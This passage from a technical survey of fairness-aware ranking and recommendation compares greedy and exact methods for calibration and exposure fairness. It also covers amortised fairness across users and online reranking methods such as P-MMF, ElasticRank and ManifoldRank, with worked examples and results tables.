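| One hidden layer (standard) | 2,113 | 0.0943 | 0.6282 |
| Two hidden layers | 3,169 | 0.0940 | 0.6210 |

Without a hidden layer, the adapter is a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the user and the item. The user's part adds the same amount to every item in that user's list, so it can't change the order. The item's part gives each item a fixed bonus that is the same for all users. This bonus achieved 69% of the standard adapter's improvement in the Gini index and reduced NDCG by 0.4%, compared with the standard adapter's 5.7%.

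The study rates the smallest adapter as poor on fairness, but it compares the adapters at different levels of accuracy. With a stronger fairness weight, the smallest adapter's fixed bonus might match the larger networks, or it might lose accuracy faster than they do. The multiplier derivation suggests that it could do well, because the target covers total exposure across all users, so the same adjustment for everyone can be optimal. One dataset can't settle the question, but training the 65-parameter version at several fairness weights and comparing its whole frontier with the standard adapter's would take little computation.

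## How close greedy lists come to the exact optimum

A greedy rule never revises a choice, so it can miss the best list. The shortfall is the most that an exact solver could add with the same scores and objective. Researchers have estimated it by proving a minimum for the greedy result and by computing the true optimum on problems small enough to solve. The proven minimums are low, often around two thirds of the optimum, but the average shortfall in simulations is usually below 1%. Several of these results use an objective other than NDCG, and a list that is optimal for one objective can do badly on another.

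### What the guarantees promise

The best-known guarantee covers objectives that are monotone (adding an item never lowers the value) and submodular (an item adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one). Suppose the aim is to choose $k$ items, and the best possible set is $S^*$. At any stage, adding all of $S^*$ would close the gap between the current value and the optimum, so at least one of its items would close $1/k$ of that gap. The greedy choice adds at least as much. After $k$ choices, the greedy set $G$ therefore satisfies

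$$f(G) \;\ge\; \Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\big)^k\Big) f(S^*) \;\ge\; \Big(1-\tfrac{1}{e}\Big) f(S^*),$$

which is at least 63% of the optimum, or 65% for ten items.

The theorem also assumes that the value is never negative and that the order of the items doesn't matter. Position discounts break the assumption about order. Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos (2024), in *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention*, extend the theory to ordered lists. Their subject is calibration, the goal of matching a list to the user's own mix of genres. They measure the match by the overlap

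$$f = \sum_g \sqrt{p_g\, q_g},$$

where $p_g$ is the share of genre $g$ that the user wants and $q_g$ is the share of attention that the list gives it. A perfect match has an overlap of 1.

If each film has a single genre and there are plenty of films in each, the greedy list has at least two thirds of the best possible overlap. The proof shows that after each greedy choice, the remaining places in the best list can be rearranged so that it loses at most half of the overlap the choice added. These losses add up to at most half of the greedy list's overlap, so the optimum is at most one and a half times the greedy value. For a broader family of overlap measures, the guarantee falls to a half. For films that mix several genres, Kleinberg and colleagues guarantee 1 − 1/*e* of the optimum with a more complicated algorithm, which optimises fractional choices and then rounds them.

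These guarantees are all too weak to help a platform choose a method. If a user wants two genres equally, a list with only one of them has an overlap of $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.707, which would satisfy the two-thirds guarantee.

The guarantees also do not cover every calibration objective. Steck's objective uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and with position weights its value can be negative, which makes a ratio to the optimum meaningless. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with two films and state that the greedy rule picks the wrong one first. With the figures they give, the rule picks the right one, so their example shows the problem with negative values but does not show the greedy rule failing.

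Greedy lists usually do much better than the guarantees, which cover the worst objective that fits the theorem's assumptions. Ranking objectives are simpler. DCG is a sum in which items don't interact, so a greedy rule maximises it exactly. A fairness or calibration term adds interactions, but a greedy rule can often still find the best list. Suppose each item has one genre, order doesn't matter, and the rule calculates each genre's share using the final length of the list. Within a genre, each further item adds less than the one before, because it has a lower score and does less to bring the genre shares closer to their targets. The best list of $N$ items then consists of the $N$ largest gains overall. A greedy rule picks those items in order, so an integer programme could not find a better list.

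### Short lists with a computed optimum

This argument fails when positions have different weights. Suppose a user wants 60% comedy and 40% drama, and the three places in a list get 40%, 30% and 30% of the attention. Putting a drama first and comedies second and third matches the target exactly. The greedy rule puts a comedy first, because comedy is the larger interest, and ends up giving comedy 70% of the attention and drama 30%, an overlap of 0.994 with the target.

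Kleinberg and colleagues tested how often such misses occur by generating random users, films and position weights. They ran 10,000 trials in each of 42 settings, with 3 to 10 films and 3 to 5 genres. For each list length, the table shows the lowest average in any setting and the worst single trial, both measured as the greedy overlap divided by the best possible overlap.

| List length | Mixed genres: lowest average | Mixed genres: worst trial | Single genre: lowest average | Single genre: worst trial |
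|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9993 | 0.927 | 1.0000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.9991 | 0.950 | 0.9987 | 0.945 |
| 4 | 0.9992 | 0.964 | 0.9969 | 0.932 |
| 5 | 0.9992 | 0.970 | 0.9958 | 0.937 |

These ratios are far above two thirds, but overlap can stay high even when a list is far from the mix the user wants. If the user wants two genres equally and a perfect match is possible, a ratio of 0.9958 corresponds to a list split 59% to 41%, which some users might notice. The worst ratio, 0.927, corresponds to a split of about 85% to 15%, which most users would notice.

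The simulations do not show how the greedy rule performs in lists of realistic length. With single-genre films, the average ratio fell with each added place as lists grew from two places to five. In longer lists it might keep falling, or it might recover because each place carries less weight and later choices can correct earlier ones more finely. Real catalogues are also less varied than random ones, and greedy choices may be harder than they were here if nearly all the best candidates share one genre. There may also be worse cases than the worst of the 10,000 random trials. The objective contains no relevance scores, so the results do not measure accuracy.

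### Integer programmes and flows for calibration

Several researchers have replaced greedy calibration with an exact solver. *A Constrained Optimization Approach for Calibrated Recommendations* (2021) accepts that greedy methods greatly improve calibration but argues that they can miss a better list. Naghiaei, Rahmani and colleagues (2022) also wrote calibration as an integer programme and compared it with the leading existing method on four base recommenders and two datasets.

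The gain from exact optimisation appears to be small. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, describes the improvement from Naghiaei's approach as slight. The difference in running time is clearer. Among the methods whose running times the survey compares, minimum-cost flow is the slowest, followed by integer programming, and Steck's greedy method is much faster than both. The survey also notes that finding the best calibrated list is NP-hard. Most systems therefore search only the recommender's top candidates, usually 100 of them.

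An integer linear programme also requires a linear objective, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence isn't linear, so the 2021 programme uses a weighted form of total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between target and actual shares. This substitution can matter more than the greedy shortfall. Suppose a user's history is 60% comedy, 30% drama and 10% documentary. One list of ten films has six comedies, four dramas and no documentary, and another has seven comedies, two dramas and one documentary. Plain total variation is 0.2 for both lists. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, with Steck's usual 1% smoothing, is 0.375 for the first and 0.029 for the second, because it heavily penalises the loss of a whole genre. Preserving small interests is a main purpose of calibration, so a greedy list that approximately minimises the divergence may serve the user better than one that exactly minimises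 plain total variation. Well-chosen weights could narrow this difference.

Minimum-cost flow can solve some allocation problems exactly without a general integer solver. It treats each recommendation as a unit sent through a network from users to items, and gives each link a capacity and a cost. If the capacities are whole numbers, some minimum-cost flow uses only whole numbers, so the result needs no rounding. *Network Flow Based Post Processing for Sales Diversity* (2017) proves that this method finds the smallest possible total deviation from a target number of recommendations per item. The method's worst-case running time grows with the number of candidate pairs times the square of the number of users and items, so doubling all three multiplies the time by about eight.

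Spotify Research's *Users' Interests are Multi-Faceted* (2023) presents a flow method for calibrating each user's list. According to *Improving Recommendations by Calibrating for User Interests*, a summary of the research by the software vendor Shaped, the method works best for lists of about 10 to 20 items. On longer lists it is slower than the alternatives and reduces miscalibration less. An exact method can't do worse than the alternatives on the objective it optimises, whatever the list length, so this result suggests that the flow method's objective differs from the miscalibration measure used to judge the lists.

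### A greedy rule for groups with unequal uncertainty

For one fairness goal, a greedy rule has a bound that a platform can calculate for each list. In *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, Rastogi and Joachims (2024) consider a recommender that predicts well for one group and poorly for another. In their example, a college's model gives 1,000 majority applicants a 90% chance of being qualified and all 2,000 minority applicants a 10% chance, because it has little information about the minority applicants. Both predictions are right on average. But sorting by them puts those 1,000 majority applicants above every minority applicant, although about 200 of the minority applicants are qualified.

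Their fairness goal, equality of opportunity, is that at every point in the list, reviewers should have seen the same fraction of each group's qualified candidates. The expected number of qualified candidates in a group is the sum of their probabilities. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are these sums, and $p_i$ is the probability for candidate $i$, the imbalance after $k$ places is

$$\delta_k = \frac{1}{R_A}\sum_{i \in A,\ i \le k} p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{R_B}\sum_{i \in B,\ i \le k} p_i .$$

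The rule sorts each group by probability. At each place, it takes whichever group's best remaining candidate brings $\delta_k$ closer to zero. The procedure takes little longer than a sort.

Another of their examples has two groups with four expected qualified candidates each. Group A starts with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and group B with 0.6 and 0.6. Taking A's first candidate would create an imbalance of 0.225 and taking B's −0.15, so B goes first. The next three places go to A, B and A, which changes the imbalance to 0.075, then −0.075, then 0.15. The first four places contain 3.0 expected qualified candidates. Sorting by probability would fill all four from group A and give 3.3.

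Rastogi and Joachims bound the loss with linear programming duality, the same theory that produces the multipliers described earlier. They compare the greedy list with the best selection of $k$ candidates whose imbalance is no larger. As a share of all the expected qualified candidates, the greedy list finds at most

$$\frac{2\,|\delta_k|}{R_A+R_B}\left|\frac{p_A-p_B}{p_A/R_A+p_B/R_B}\right|$$

fewer, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the last candidates taken from each group. If the imbalance is zero, the bound is zero and the greedy selection is exactly optimal.

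In the example, the bound on the loss after four places is 0.03, or 0.24 of a candidate, but the greedy selection actually loses nothing. If group B's probabilities are raised by 50%, its 0.6 ties with A's 0.9, and the greedy selection contains the four highest adjusted scores. Its imbalance in favour of A is also the largest allowed, so no permitted selection or mixture of selections can do better.

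After one place, the bound is again 0.24, and this time a lottery could gain that much. Drawing A's best candidate 80% of the time and B's best otherwise would raise the expected number from 0.60 to 0.84, with an average imbalance of 0.15. No single candidate with a probability above the 0.6 of B's best candidate meets the limit, so the bound here measures the loss from not randomising rather than from a bad greedy choice.

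The rule also worked well in 100 simulations with about 30 candidates per group, where the model was much less certain about one group. Unfairness here is the sum of the absolute imbalances over all positions, and effectiveness is how much better the ranking is than a random order at placing qualified candidates early.

| Method | Unfairness | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by probability | 15.41 | 12.11 |
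| FA\*IR | 13.33 | 11.98 |
| Places in proportion to group size | 11.09 | 10.07 |
| Exposure in proportion to relevance | 9.23 | 11.59 |
| Equal-opportunity rule | 1.07 | 10.44 |

The rule was designed to reduce the unfairness measure, so its lead on that measure is expected. It also kept 86% of the effectiveness of sorting, which is more informative. When the model was almost equally certain about both groups, it kept more than 99%. The rule extends to several groups with a similar bound, but only if each candidate belongs to just one group. It also needs probabilities that are right on average within each group, which a recommender may not provide for a group it has little training data on.

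### The fewest swaps and the top ten places

The exposure method in that table can meet its own requirement and still be unfair by another measure. Similarly, an algorithm can make the smallest possible change to a ranking and still make the part of the list that people read less accurate. *Fair Bubble Sort* (Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example.

Their method handles attributes such as age or income without dividing people into groups. It looks at every pair of people in the list and counts how often the older one ranks higher and how often the younger one does. The list is perfectly fair if the two counts are equal. Swapping two neighbours changes the order of only that pair, so the difference between the counts changes by exactly two. If the difference is $\Delta_0$ and the fairness requirement allows $\Delta^*$, the list needs

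$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\Delta_0-\Delta^*}{2} \right\rceil$$

swaps. Fair Bubble Sort keeps swapping neighbours whose order belongs to the more common kind until the requirement holds. No method can comply with fewer swaps, so this greedy procedure is exactly optimal for the number of pairs it reverses.

Many lists can share that optimum. Suppose four applicants have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and the higher-scoring applicant in each pair is also the older one. All six pairs favour the older person, so perfect fairness takes three swaps. Six different lists are exactly three swaps away, and these are three of them:

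| Scores in list order | Pairs reversed | Total score gap of reversed pairs | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.949 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.970 |
| 0.5, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.898 |

These lists all require the same number of swaps. A second version of the algorithm always makes the swap with the smallest score gap, which produces the first list. That list has the smallest total gap of the six, but the second list has the highest NDCG because it keeps the best applicant on top. Score gaps don't reflect that swapping first and second place affects many more readers than swapping third and fourth.

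The score-gap version had the best trade-off between fairness and total score gap on all four datasets Ferrara and colleagues tested. They then calculated NDCG from the original scores, at the fairness level of LinkedIn's DetConstSort, the fairest group-based method. For DetConstSort, they divided people into ten bands by age or another attribute, or three bands for German Credit. They also ran a third version, which makes the swap that loses the least DCG.

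| Dataset | Measure | DetConstSort | Score-gap version | DCG version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | NDCG@10 | 1.000 | 0.889 | 1.000 |
| COMPAS | NDCG, full list | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| German Credit | NDCG@10 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Law School | NDCG@10 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Communities and Crime | NDCG@10 | 0.944 | 0.826 | 1.000 |
| Communities and Crime | NDCG, full list | 0.951 | 0.980 | 0.995 |

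All three versions make the minimum number of swaps, but the score-gap version did worse than DetConstSort in the top ten on three of the four datasets. On COMPAS, where both methods were almost perfectly fair, the score-gap version's NDCG@10 was 11% lower. Measuring each swap by DCG instead of the score gap removed this loss. The DCG version is a greedy heuristic for the right objective. It is not guaranteed to reach the best NDCG, but it beat or matched the other two versions on every measure in the table.

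Its perfect scores also arise because the fairness measure gives every pair equal weight, regardless of position. COMPAS has 7,214 people, so the algorithm can reach near-perfect fairness by rearranging the middle and bottom of the list, where swaps barely reduce DCG. An NDCG@10 of 1.000 means that the top ten scores hardly changed. An employer or judge who read only the first page might therefore see little of the improvement in fairness. A platform concerned about the first page would need a fairness measure that, like DCG, gives less weight to lower positions.

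Ferrara and colleagues also checked how close the score-gap version comes to the smallest possible total gap, using the numbers 1 to $n$ as scores. For lists of three to nine items, they tried every order of the attribute and found the optimum by checking all possible rankings. In these 699,282 cases, the greedy total was never more than 1.46 times the minimum. For 20, 50 and 100 items, they used an exact integer solver with a limit of three minutes per case. In the 542 cases it solved, the worst ratio was 1.31. The general proven bound for 100 items is 99, again far above the measured ratios.

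The ratio of 1.31 is not comparable with the 0.996 found for calibration, because the first divides one loss by another and the second divides one value by another. When solvers are compared, the same shortfall can look large as a ratio of losses and negligible as a ratio of values. In the four-applicant example, the first list in the table loses 1.66 times as much DCG as the second, yet it keeps 98% of the second list's DCG.

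The integer programme needs a variable for every pair of items and two constraints for every set of three items. A list of 50 items needs 1,225 variables and 39,202 constraints. A programme of this size is practical for checking a greedy method offline.

### Where one-at-a-time choices go wrong

The clearest risk for greedy rules is overlapping groups. Suppose a shortlist of two must include a woman, a person over 50 and a person from a particular region. The candidates are a woman of 30 from elsewhere, scored 0.9, a woman of 55 from elsewhere, scored 0.8, and a man of 30 from the region, scored 0.7. A simple greedy rule picks the first woman, so the second person must be both over 50 and from the region. No candidate is both, although the other two together meet every requirement. A rule could avoid this by checking before each choice that a valid list is still possible, but with many overlapping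 properties that check is itself the NP-hard problem that Celis and colleagues identified.

Tight quotas can stop a greedy method even when groups don't overlap, so methods need to look ahead more as quotas tighten. For example, LinkedIn's DetGreedy can have one place left when two groups both need it. Allowing a shortfall of one candidate there would let it continue and correct the shortfall at the next place.

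Greedy rules also do worse when fairness has much more weight than accuracy, as they did in Singh and colleagues' simulations. For example, a list might have six equally relevant items, three from each of groups A and B, with the goal of making the groups' total exposure as equal as possible. A greedy rule that keeps the running totals close builds the list A, B, B, A, B, A, with totals of 1.787 for A and 1.518 for B. The best list is A, B, B, B, A, A, with totals of 1.743 and 1.562, so the greedy gap is 48% larger than necessary. The greedy rule misses the best list because it would have to let group B get well ahead after four places before giving A the last two. If the items had clearly different scores and accuracy mattered more, the scores would settle most of these choices, and the greedy rule would have fewer chances to go wrong.

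For a single list with two groups, a platform can avoid this error without an integer solver by checking every arrangement of the groups. The best list keeps each group in score order, so the platform only has to choose which positions go to which group. Six items, three from each group, have 20 possible arrangements. Twenty items, ten from each group, have 184,756, and checking them all takes only a few million additions.

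## Sharing exposure across many users

Amortised fairness, which counts exposure over many lists, reduces recommendation quality less than fairness within each list, but it makes each list depend on the others. Researchers have handled this with integer programmes, with algorithms that solve for all users at once, and with online methods that keep running totals of exposure and adjust the scores for each new user.

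### Compensation in other lists

A provider that ranks low for users who don't want its items can make up the lost exposure with users who do. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021) show how much this can matter in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*. In a small version of their example, ten users each see one item from a catalogue of ten. Each user has a different favourite, worth 1 to them, and values the other nine items at 1/9 each. If all users see their favourites, every item gets one view and no user could do better.

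Suppose instead that each user's own list must give all ten items equal exposure. A list with one place can only do this by drawing the item at random, so each user's expected value falls to

$$\frac{1}{10}\times 1 + \frac{9}{10}\times\frac{1}{9} = 0.2 .$$

Every item still gets one view on average. Users lose 80% of the value, and no provider gains anything. The exposure linear programme would cause the same loss if a platform ran it separately for each user.

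Making exposure proportional to relevance within each list is less wasteful but still costly. Each user then sees their favourite half the time and keeps about 56% of the value. (The formula that Do and colleagues give implies 61%, but the probabilities in their proof add up to more than 1.)

In this example, users' tastes match the supply of items perfectly. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, 2024) studies cases where they don't. Its model recommends one item to each user and measures the user's outcome as a fraction of what their favourite item is worth to them. An item's outcome is measured as a fraction of what it would get if every user saw it. The system maximises the outcome of the worst-off user, while guaranteeing the worst-off item at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the highest minimum outcome attainable for items.

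They prove that, in a population of two types of user with opposite preferences, users lose less value under this guarantee when tastes are more diverse. With two items and equal numbers of each type, users lose nothing, because each item is the favourite of half of them. If everyone strongly prefers the same item, users lose about one percentage point of value for each percentage point of exposure guaranteed to the other item.

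The researchers then built a prototype recommender for computer science preprints on arXiv, with authors as users. They estimated an author's interest in a 2020 paper by how similar its text was to the closest match among the author's earlier papers. Without a fairness requirement, more than 47% of papers had less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any user, even when there were as many users as papers.

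In samples of 200 papers and 500 authors, papers could be guaranteed up to about 90% of the attainable minimum with little loss to the worst-off author. Beyond that point, the loss rose steeply. It was also larger when all the authors in a sample had similar interests, as the theorem predicts. These losses are measured in estimated interest, not real readers' responses. The estimates only weakly predicted which papers authors later cited, with an adjusted R² of 0.089.

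Greenwood and colleagues therefore advise platforms to apply item fairness across all users rather than within separate sub-markets. Setting the same exposure target in every country or user segment limits how far a platform can offset an item's low exposure in one segment with higher exposure in another, and this offsetting helps keep the accuracy loss from amortised fairness small.

Adding up exposure can also hide unfairness. *What's in a Query* (2025) argues that earlier work on amortised fairness leaves out important information about the queries, which can make rankings appear fairer than they are. For instance, a hotel gains little from ranking first in a search for noisy hotels, but a running total of exposure would count it the same as ranking first in a search for quiet ones.

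### Users whose tastes the system has misjudged

The burden of compensation falls first on users whose item scores are close together, because a small bonus is enough to change their lists. Some of these users are indifferent between the items, but others are new, and their scores are close only because the system estimated them by averaging other people's tastes.

Suppose there are three papers. Half the users value the first at 1 and the last at almost 0, and the other half have the opposite preferences. Everyone values the middle paper at 0.1, so nobody would see it without a fairness requirement. A new user's scores are averages of these values, about 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5. A new user therefore appears to lose only 0.4 when shown the middle paper, while a known user loses 0.9. An optimiser will show the middle paper to new users for this reason, although they too would lose 0.9 compared with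 their real favourite.

Greenwood and colleagues prove that this effect can be severe. They measure the share of the worst-off user's attainable value that is lost because of wrong estimates. In a population like this one, that loss need be no more than half without item fairness, but it can approach 100% with the strictest item fairness. Protecting the worst-off user in the objective doesn't prevent this, because the optimiser calculates that user's outcome from the same wrong estimates.

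The arXiv experiment did not show the extra harm on average. The researchers treated a random 10% of authors as new and estimated their interests from everyone else's. The worst-off of these authors already did so badly without an item-fairness requirement that adding one hardly lowered their outcome. The gap in outcomes between authors with correct estimates and those with incorrect ones even shrank at the strictest requirement, because authors with correct estimates lost more. The theorem describes a worst case, and these are averages over ten samples, so the two results are compatible. In this recommender, better estimates for new users would have helped them more than a weaker fairness requirement.

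### Biega's integer programme

Biega and colleagues proposed one of the first methods for amortised fairness. It builds each list as the request arrives, without knowing which requests will follow. Let $A_i$ and $R_i$ be the attention and relevance that item $i$ has accumulated so far, $r_i$ its relevance in the current list and $w_j$ the share of attention that position $j$ receives. The variable $X_{ij}$ is 1 if item $i$ takes position $j$ and 0 otherwise. The programme is

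$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_X \quad & \sum_i \sum_j \left|A_i + w_j - (R_i + r_i)\right| X_{ij} \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \mathrm{DCG@}k \ge \theta \cdot \mathrm{IDCG@}k ,
\end{aligned}
$$

with one item in each position and one position for each item. The threshold $\theta$ is a floor for NDCG, and a floor of 0 allows any order.

The number of variables grows with the square of the number of items, so the researchers reranked only 100 candidates at a time. These were the $k$ most relevant items and those with the largest shortfall of attention.

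Without the quality floor, this problem doesn't need a solver. Let $d_i = R_i + r_i - A_i$ be the attention owed to item $i$. The programme matches items to positions to minimise the total difference between $d_i$ and $w_j$, and sorting both in descending order always achieves this. Biega and colleagues used this sort as a baseline and expected it to perform similarly to the programme with $\theta = 0$. For the same candidates, it solves that programme exactly.

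The four-item list used so far (a1 0.9, a2 0.8, b1 0.7, b2 0.5) shows the difference. Suppose the system has already shown this list once in its original order and must now choose a second list. Unfairness here is the total absolute difference between accumulated attention and accumulated relevance.

| Rule for the second list | Second list | Its NDCG | Unfairness after both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
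| Repeat the original order | a1, a2, b1, b2 | 1.000 | 0.320 |
| Integer programme, floor of 0.98 | a2, a1, b1, b2 | 0.981 | 0.202 |
| Sort by attention owed | a2, b1, a1, b2 | 0.968 | 0.170 |

Biega and colleagues tested the method on Airbnb apartments in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guest ratings as relevance. They repeated one ranking 20,000 times and assumed that all attention went to first place. Unfairness grew steadily under the original order, but did not grow significantly under the sort by attention owed or the programme without a floor. This is an easy case because guest ratings are mostly high and close together. On artificial data with exponentially falling scores, a floor of 0.5 or higher prevented the programme from changing which item ranked first.

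Fairness improved further when the researchers alternated seven rankings based on different ratings, such as cleanliness and location. An apartment could then receive attention in the rankings where it deserved a high place. In a test on the question-and-answer site StackExchange, each author appeared in few rankings, so compensating them took longer.

A small change would turn the programme into rescoring. If it penalised the squared difference $(w_j - d_i)^2$, the only part that depended on the order would be $-2\,w_j d_i$. With a multiplier for the quality floor, and attention weights proportional to the discounts in DCG, the best list would then be a sort by

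$$s_i + \lambda d_i ,$$

where $\lambda$ depends on the multiplier. Each item's bonus is proportional to the attention it is owed. As with other multipliers, a single list might overshoot the floor or need a tie-break. Most online methods use an adjustment of this kind.

### Solving for all users at once

A platform that knows which users to expect can plan their lists together. A full table of probabilities would need an entry for every user, item and position, which is more than 3 trillion entries for 15,000 users and 15,000 items. Do and colleagues avoid the table with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a method from 1956 that replaces a curved objective with a series of linear ones. Their objective is

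$$W = (1-\lambda)\sum_u \psi(U_u) + \lambda \sum_i \psi(e_i),$$

where $U_u$ is the expected DCG of user $u$ and $e_i$ is the total exposure of item $i$. The function $\psi$ is increasing and concave, such as a logarithm, so helping someone who has little raises $W$ more than giving the same amount to someone who has a lot. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It calculates how much $W$ would rise with slightly more utility for each user or slightly more exposure for each item.
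2. It uses these values to adjust the base scores and sorts every user's items.
3. In round $t$, it adds the new lists to each user's current mixture with a weight of $2/(t+2)$.
4. It repeats these steps until the improvement is small.

With a logarithm for $\psi$, the adjusted score in step 2 is equivalent to

$$s_{u,i} + \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\cdot\frac{U_u}{e_i} .$$

An item with half the exposure of another gets twice the bonus. The bonus is also larger for users who are already well served, so their recommendations lose more accuracy. Every list in the final mixture ranks items by an adjusted score, and the distance from the optimum shrinks in proportion to $1/t$.

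The researchers ran 5,000 rounds on listening records from about 1,900 users of the music service Last.fm. When the Gini index of exposure was 0.5 or lower, their method preserved more user utility than three alternatives at the same Gini index. But one alternative, which penalised the standard deviation of exposure, did better than their method when they measured inequality by standard deviation. They calculated utility from predicted preferences, so the experiment tests the optimiser and not the predictions.

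Do and colleagues also criticise the goal of giving each item exposure in proportion to its total relevance. They construct cases where pursuing this goal makes exposure less equal and lowers users' total utility by almost a sixth compared with maximising $W$. A platform that chooses this goal to help items with little exposure could therefore harm both those items and its users.

### Online methods as a score adjustment

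The batch algorithm reprocesses all users in every round, while a live system has to answer each request as it arrives. Most online methods use an adjusted score like the one in the equilibrium theorem of *The Attention Market*, a base score minus a term for the provider or group that owns the item. Xu and colleagues treat this as a template for online reranking. For each user, the system calculates the terms from past exposure, sorts the items by adjusted score, shows the top $K$ and updates the exposure totals. The methods differ mainly in how they calculate the term.

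| Method | How it sets the group term |
|---|---|
| Min-regularizer | Penalises the gap between a provider's exposure and that of the worst-off |
| CPFair | Treats reranking as a knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set within a limit) and derives fairness scores from a greedy solution |
| P-MMF | Learns a price for each provider, with the aim of raising the lowest exposure |
| FairSync | Adjusts the terms by online gradient descent so that each group reaches a minimum exposure |
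| ElasticRank | Compares a group's total with that of a better-off reference group |
| ManifoldRank | Applies a formula to the groups' totals and scales the result for each user |
| Online Frank–Wolfe | Calculates how much a little more exposure would improve the fairness objective |

*P-MMF* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) shows why a group term can replace a large optimisation problem. It starts with an integer programme that maximises the average total score plus a weight times the lowest provider exposure. For the version of the Steam games data in *The Attention Market*, with 4,444 users, 1,237 games and 43 groups, this programme would have about 5.5 million yes-or-no variables. Its dual problem has only 43 unknowns, one for each group. A higher value lowers the scores of that group's items. P-MMF updates these values by gradient descent as users arrive, and excludes any provider that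 has reached its maximum exposure. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the result can fall short of a plan made with full knowledge of the users.

ElasticRank replaces this learning process with a formula. Let $v_g$ be the sum of the base scores of all items shown so far from group $g$, and let $a$ be a reference group, usually one of the better-off ones. The bonus is

$$(1-t)\,v_g^{-t}\left(v_a^{1-t} - v_g^{1-t}\right),$$

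where Xu and colleagues choose $t$ between 1 and 2. With $t = 2$ and a reference total of 10, a group with a total of 2 gets a bonus of 0.1, while a group with a total of 20 loses only about 0.0001. At this setting, the method works almost entirely by subsidising poor groups.

ManifoldRank, the new method in *The Attention Market*, has a more flexible formula with two fairness parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -1$, it reduces to a bonus of

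$$\frac{\zeta_u}{v_g^2}, \qquad \zeta_u = a_e \times \text{entropy}(s_u) - a_s \times \text{skewness}(s_u).$$

The factor $\zeta_u$ makes the correction stronger for users whose scores are evenly spread and weaker for those with a few clear favourites. The weights $a_e$ and $a_s$ need tuning, and the formula allows $\zeta_u$ to become negative, which would turn the bonus into a penalty.

Xu and colleagues reason that a user with broad tastes loses little from a correction. But an ordinary bonus already protects users with clear favourites, because it can't overcome a large gap between scores. If the system estimates new users' tastes by averaging, the factor also increases the correction for them, since averaged scores tend to be more even. These are the users who bear the loss from fairness in Greenwood and colleagues' theorem. The study reports no comparison of ManifoldRank with and without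 the factor, so the factor's contribution is unclear.

*Fast Online Ranking with Fairness of Exposure* (Usunier, Do and Dohmatob, 2022) turns the Frank–Wolfe algorithm into an online method. The method uses nearly the same adjusted score as the batch version, but calculates it from each item's average exposure and each user's average utility so far. A small constant prevents division by zero for items that nobody has seen. Each request takes little more computation than an ordinary sort, and the number of stored totals grows with the number of users plus the number of items.

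If the correction uses average exposure, the bonus settles as more users arrive. Usunier and colleagues prove that the expected distance from the optimum shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ requests. If the correction uses total exposure, the bonus can fade. In ManifoldRank with $\zeta_u = 1$ and the parameters above, a group that needs a bonus of 0.01 to enter a list stops getting it once its total exposure passes 10, however many users the platform has served. This setting supports an absolute amount of exposure more than a share, so a platform may need to retune it for a longer period or more traffic.

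FairCo, an online method from 2020, multiplies the exposure gap by the number of lists shown so far, so a gap that persists eventually outweighs relevance. This drives the gap towards zero but does not guarantee users' utility.

Usunier and colleagues compared their online method with the batch algorithm on 15,000 Last.fm users and 15,000 artists. With the same amount of computation, the online method was closer to the optimum during the first 1,000 epochs (an epoch has as many requests as there are users), but the batch algorithm eventually overtook it. When fairness had a large weight, the online method met the fairness goal quickly but gave users poor recommendations at first. Increasing the weight gradually avoided this early loss in quality.

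### Tests of the online methods

*The Attention Market* contains the broadest comparison of these methods, though it leaves out online Frank–Wolfe. Xu and colleagues used seven datasets and three base recommenders, and tried more than 50 settings of the trade-off between accuracy and fairness for each combination. No earlier method was consistently best.

They then compared the methods in detail using one base recommender, SASRec, keeping NDCG above 99% of its original value. The table shows some of the results for elastic fairness (EF), which averages a family of fairness indices. EF is 0 under perfect equality, and lower values are less fair. The first column comes from the earlier ElasticRank paper, in which Xu and colleagues used matrix factorisation (MF) as the base recommender and kept NDCG close to 99%.

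| Method | Steam, MF, lists of 10 | Steam, SASRec, lists of 10 | Steam, SASRec, lists of 20 | Amazon Music, SASRec, lists of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-regularizer | −1.35 | −20.33 | −4.98 | −15.91 |
| CPFair | −1.57 | −12.80 | −2.09 | −15.88 |
| P-MMF | −0.92 | −26.33 | −2.11 | −2.80 |
| FairSync | not tested | −3.55 | −5.92 | −2.82 |
| ElasticRank | −0.83 | −4.95 | −2.22 | −4.91 |
| ManifoldRank | not tested | −3.40 | −1.89 | −2.38 |

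On Steam with lists of 10, P-MMF was fairer than the min-regularizer and CPFair with one base recommender, but less fair than both with the other. List length also changed how the methods ranked, with FairSync second best for lists of 10 and worst for lists of 20. A platform therefore can't safely choose a method based on results for a different base recommender or list length.

Measured by EF, the simple min-regularizer beat P-MMF on Steam with SASRec and lists of ten, but lost by a wide margin on Amazon Music. EF exaggerates both differences because it is extremely sensitive to the poorest group. Its formula implies that the poorest of the 43 Steam groups had at most 0.06% of the total score with the min-regularizer and 0.04% with P-MMF. P-MMF was slightly fairer on Steam by the Gini index (0.668 against 0.676) and also did better on a measure of the worst-off fifth of groups. On Amazon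 Music, the two methods were almost equal on these two measures.

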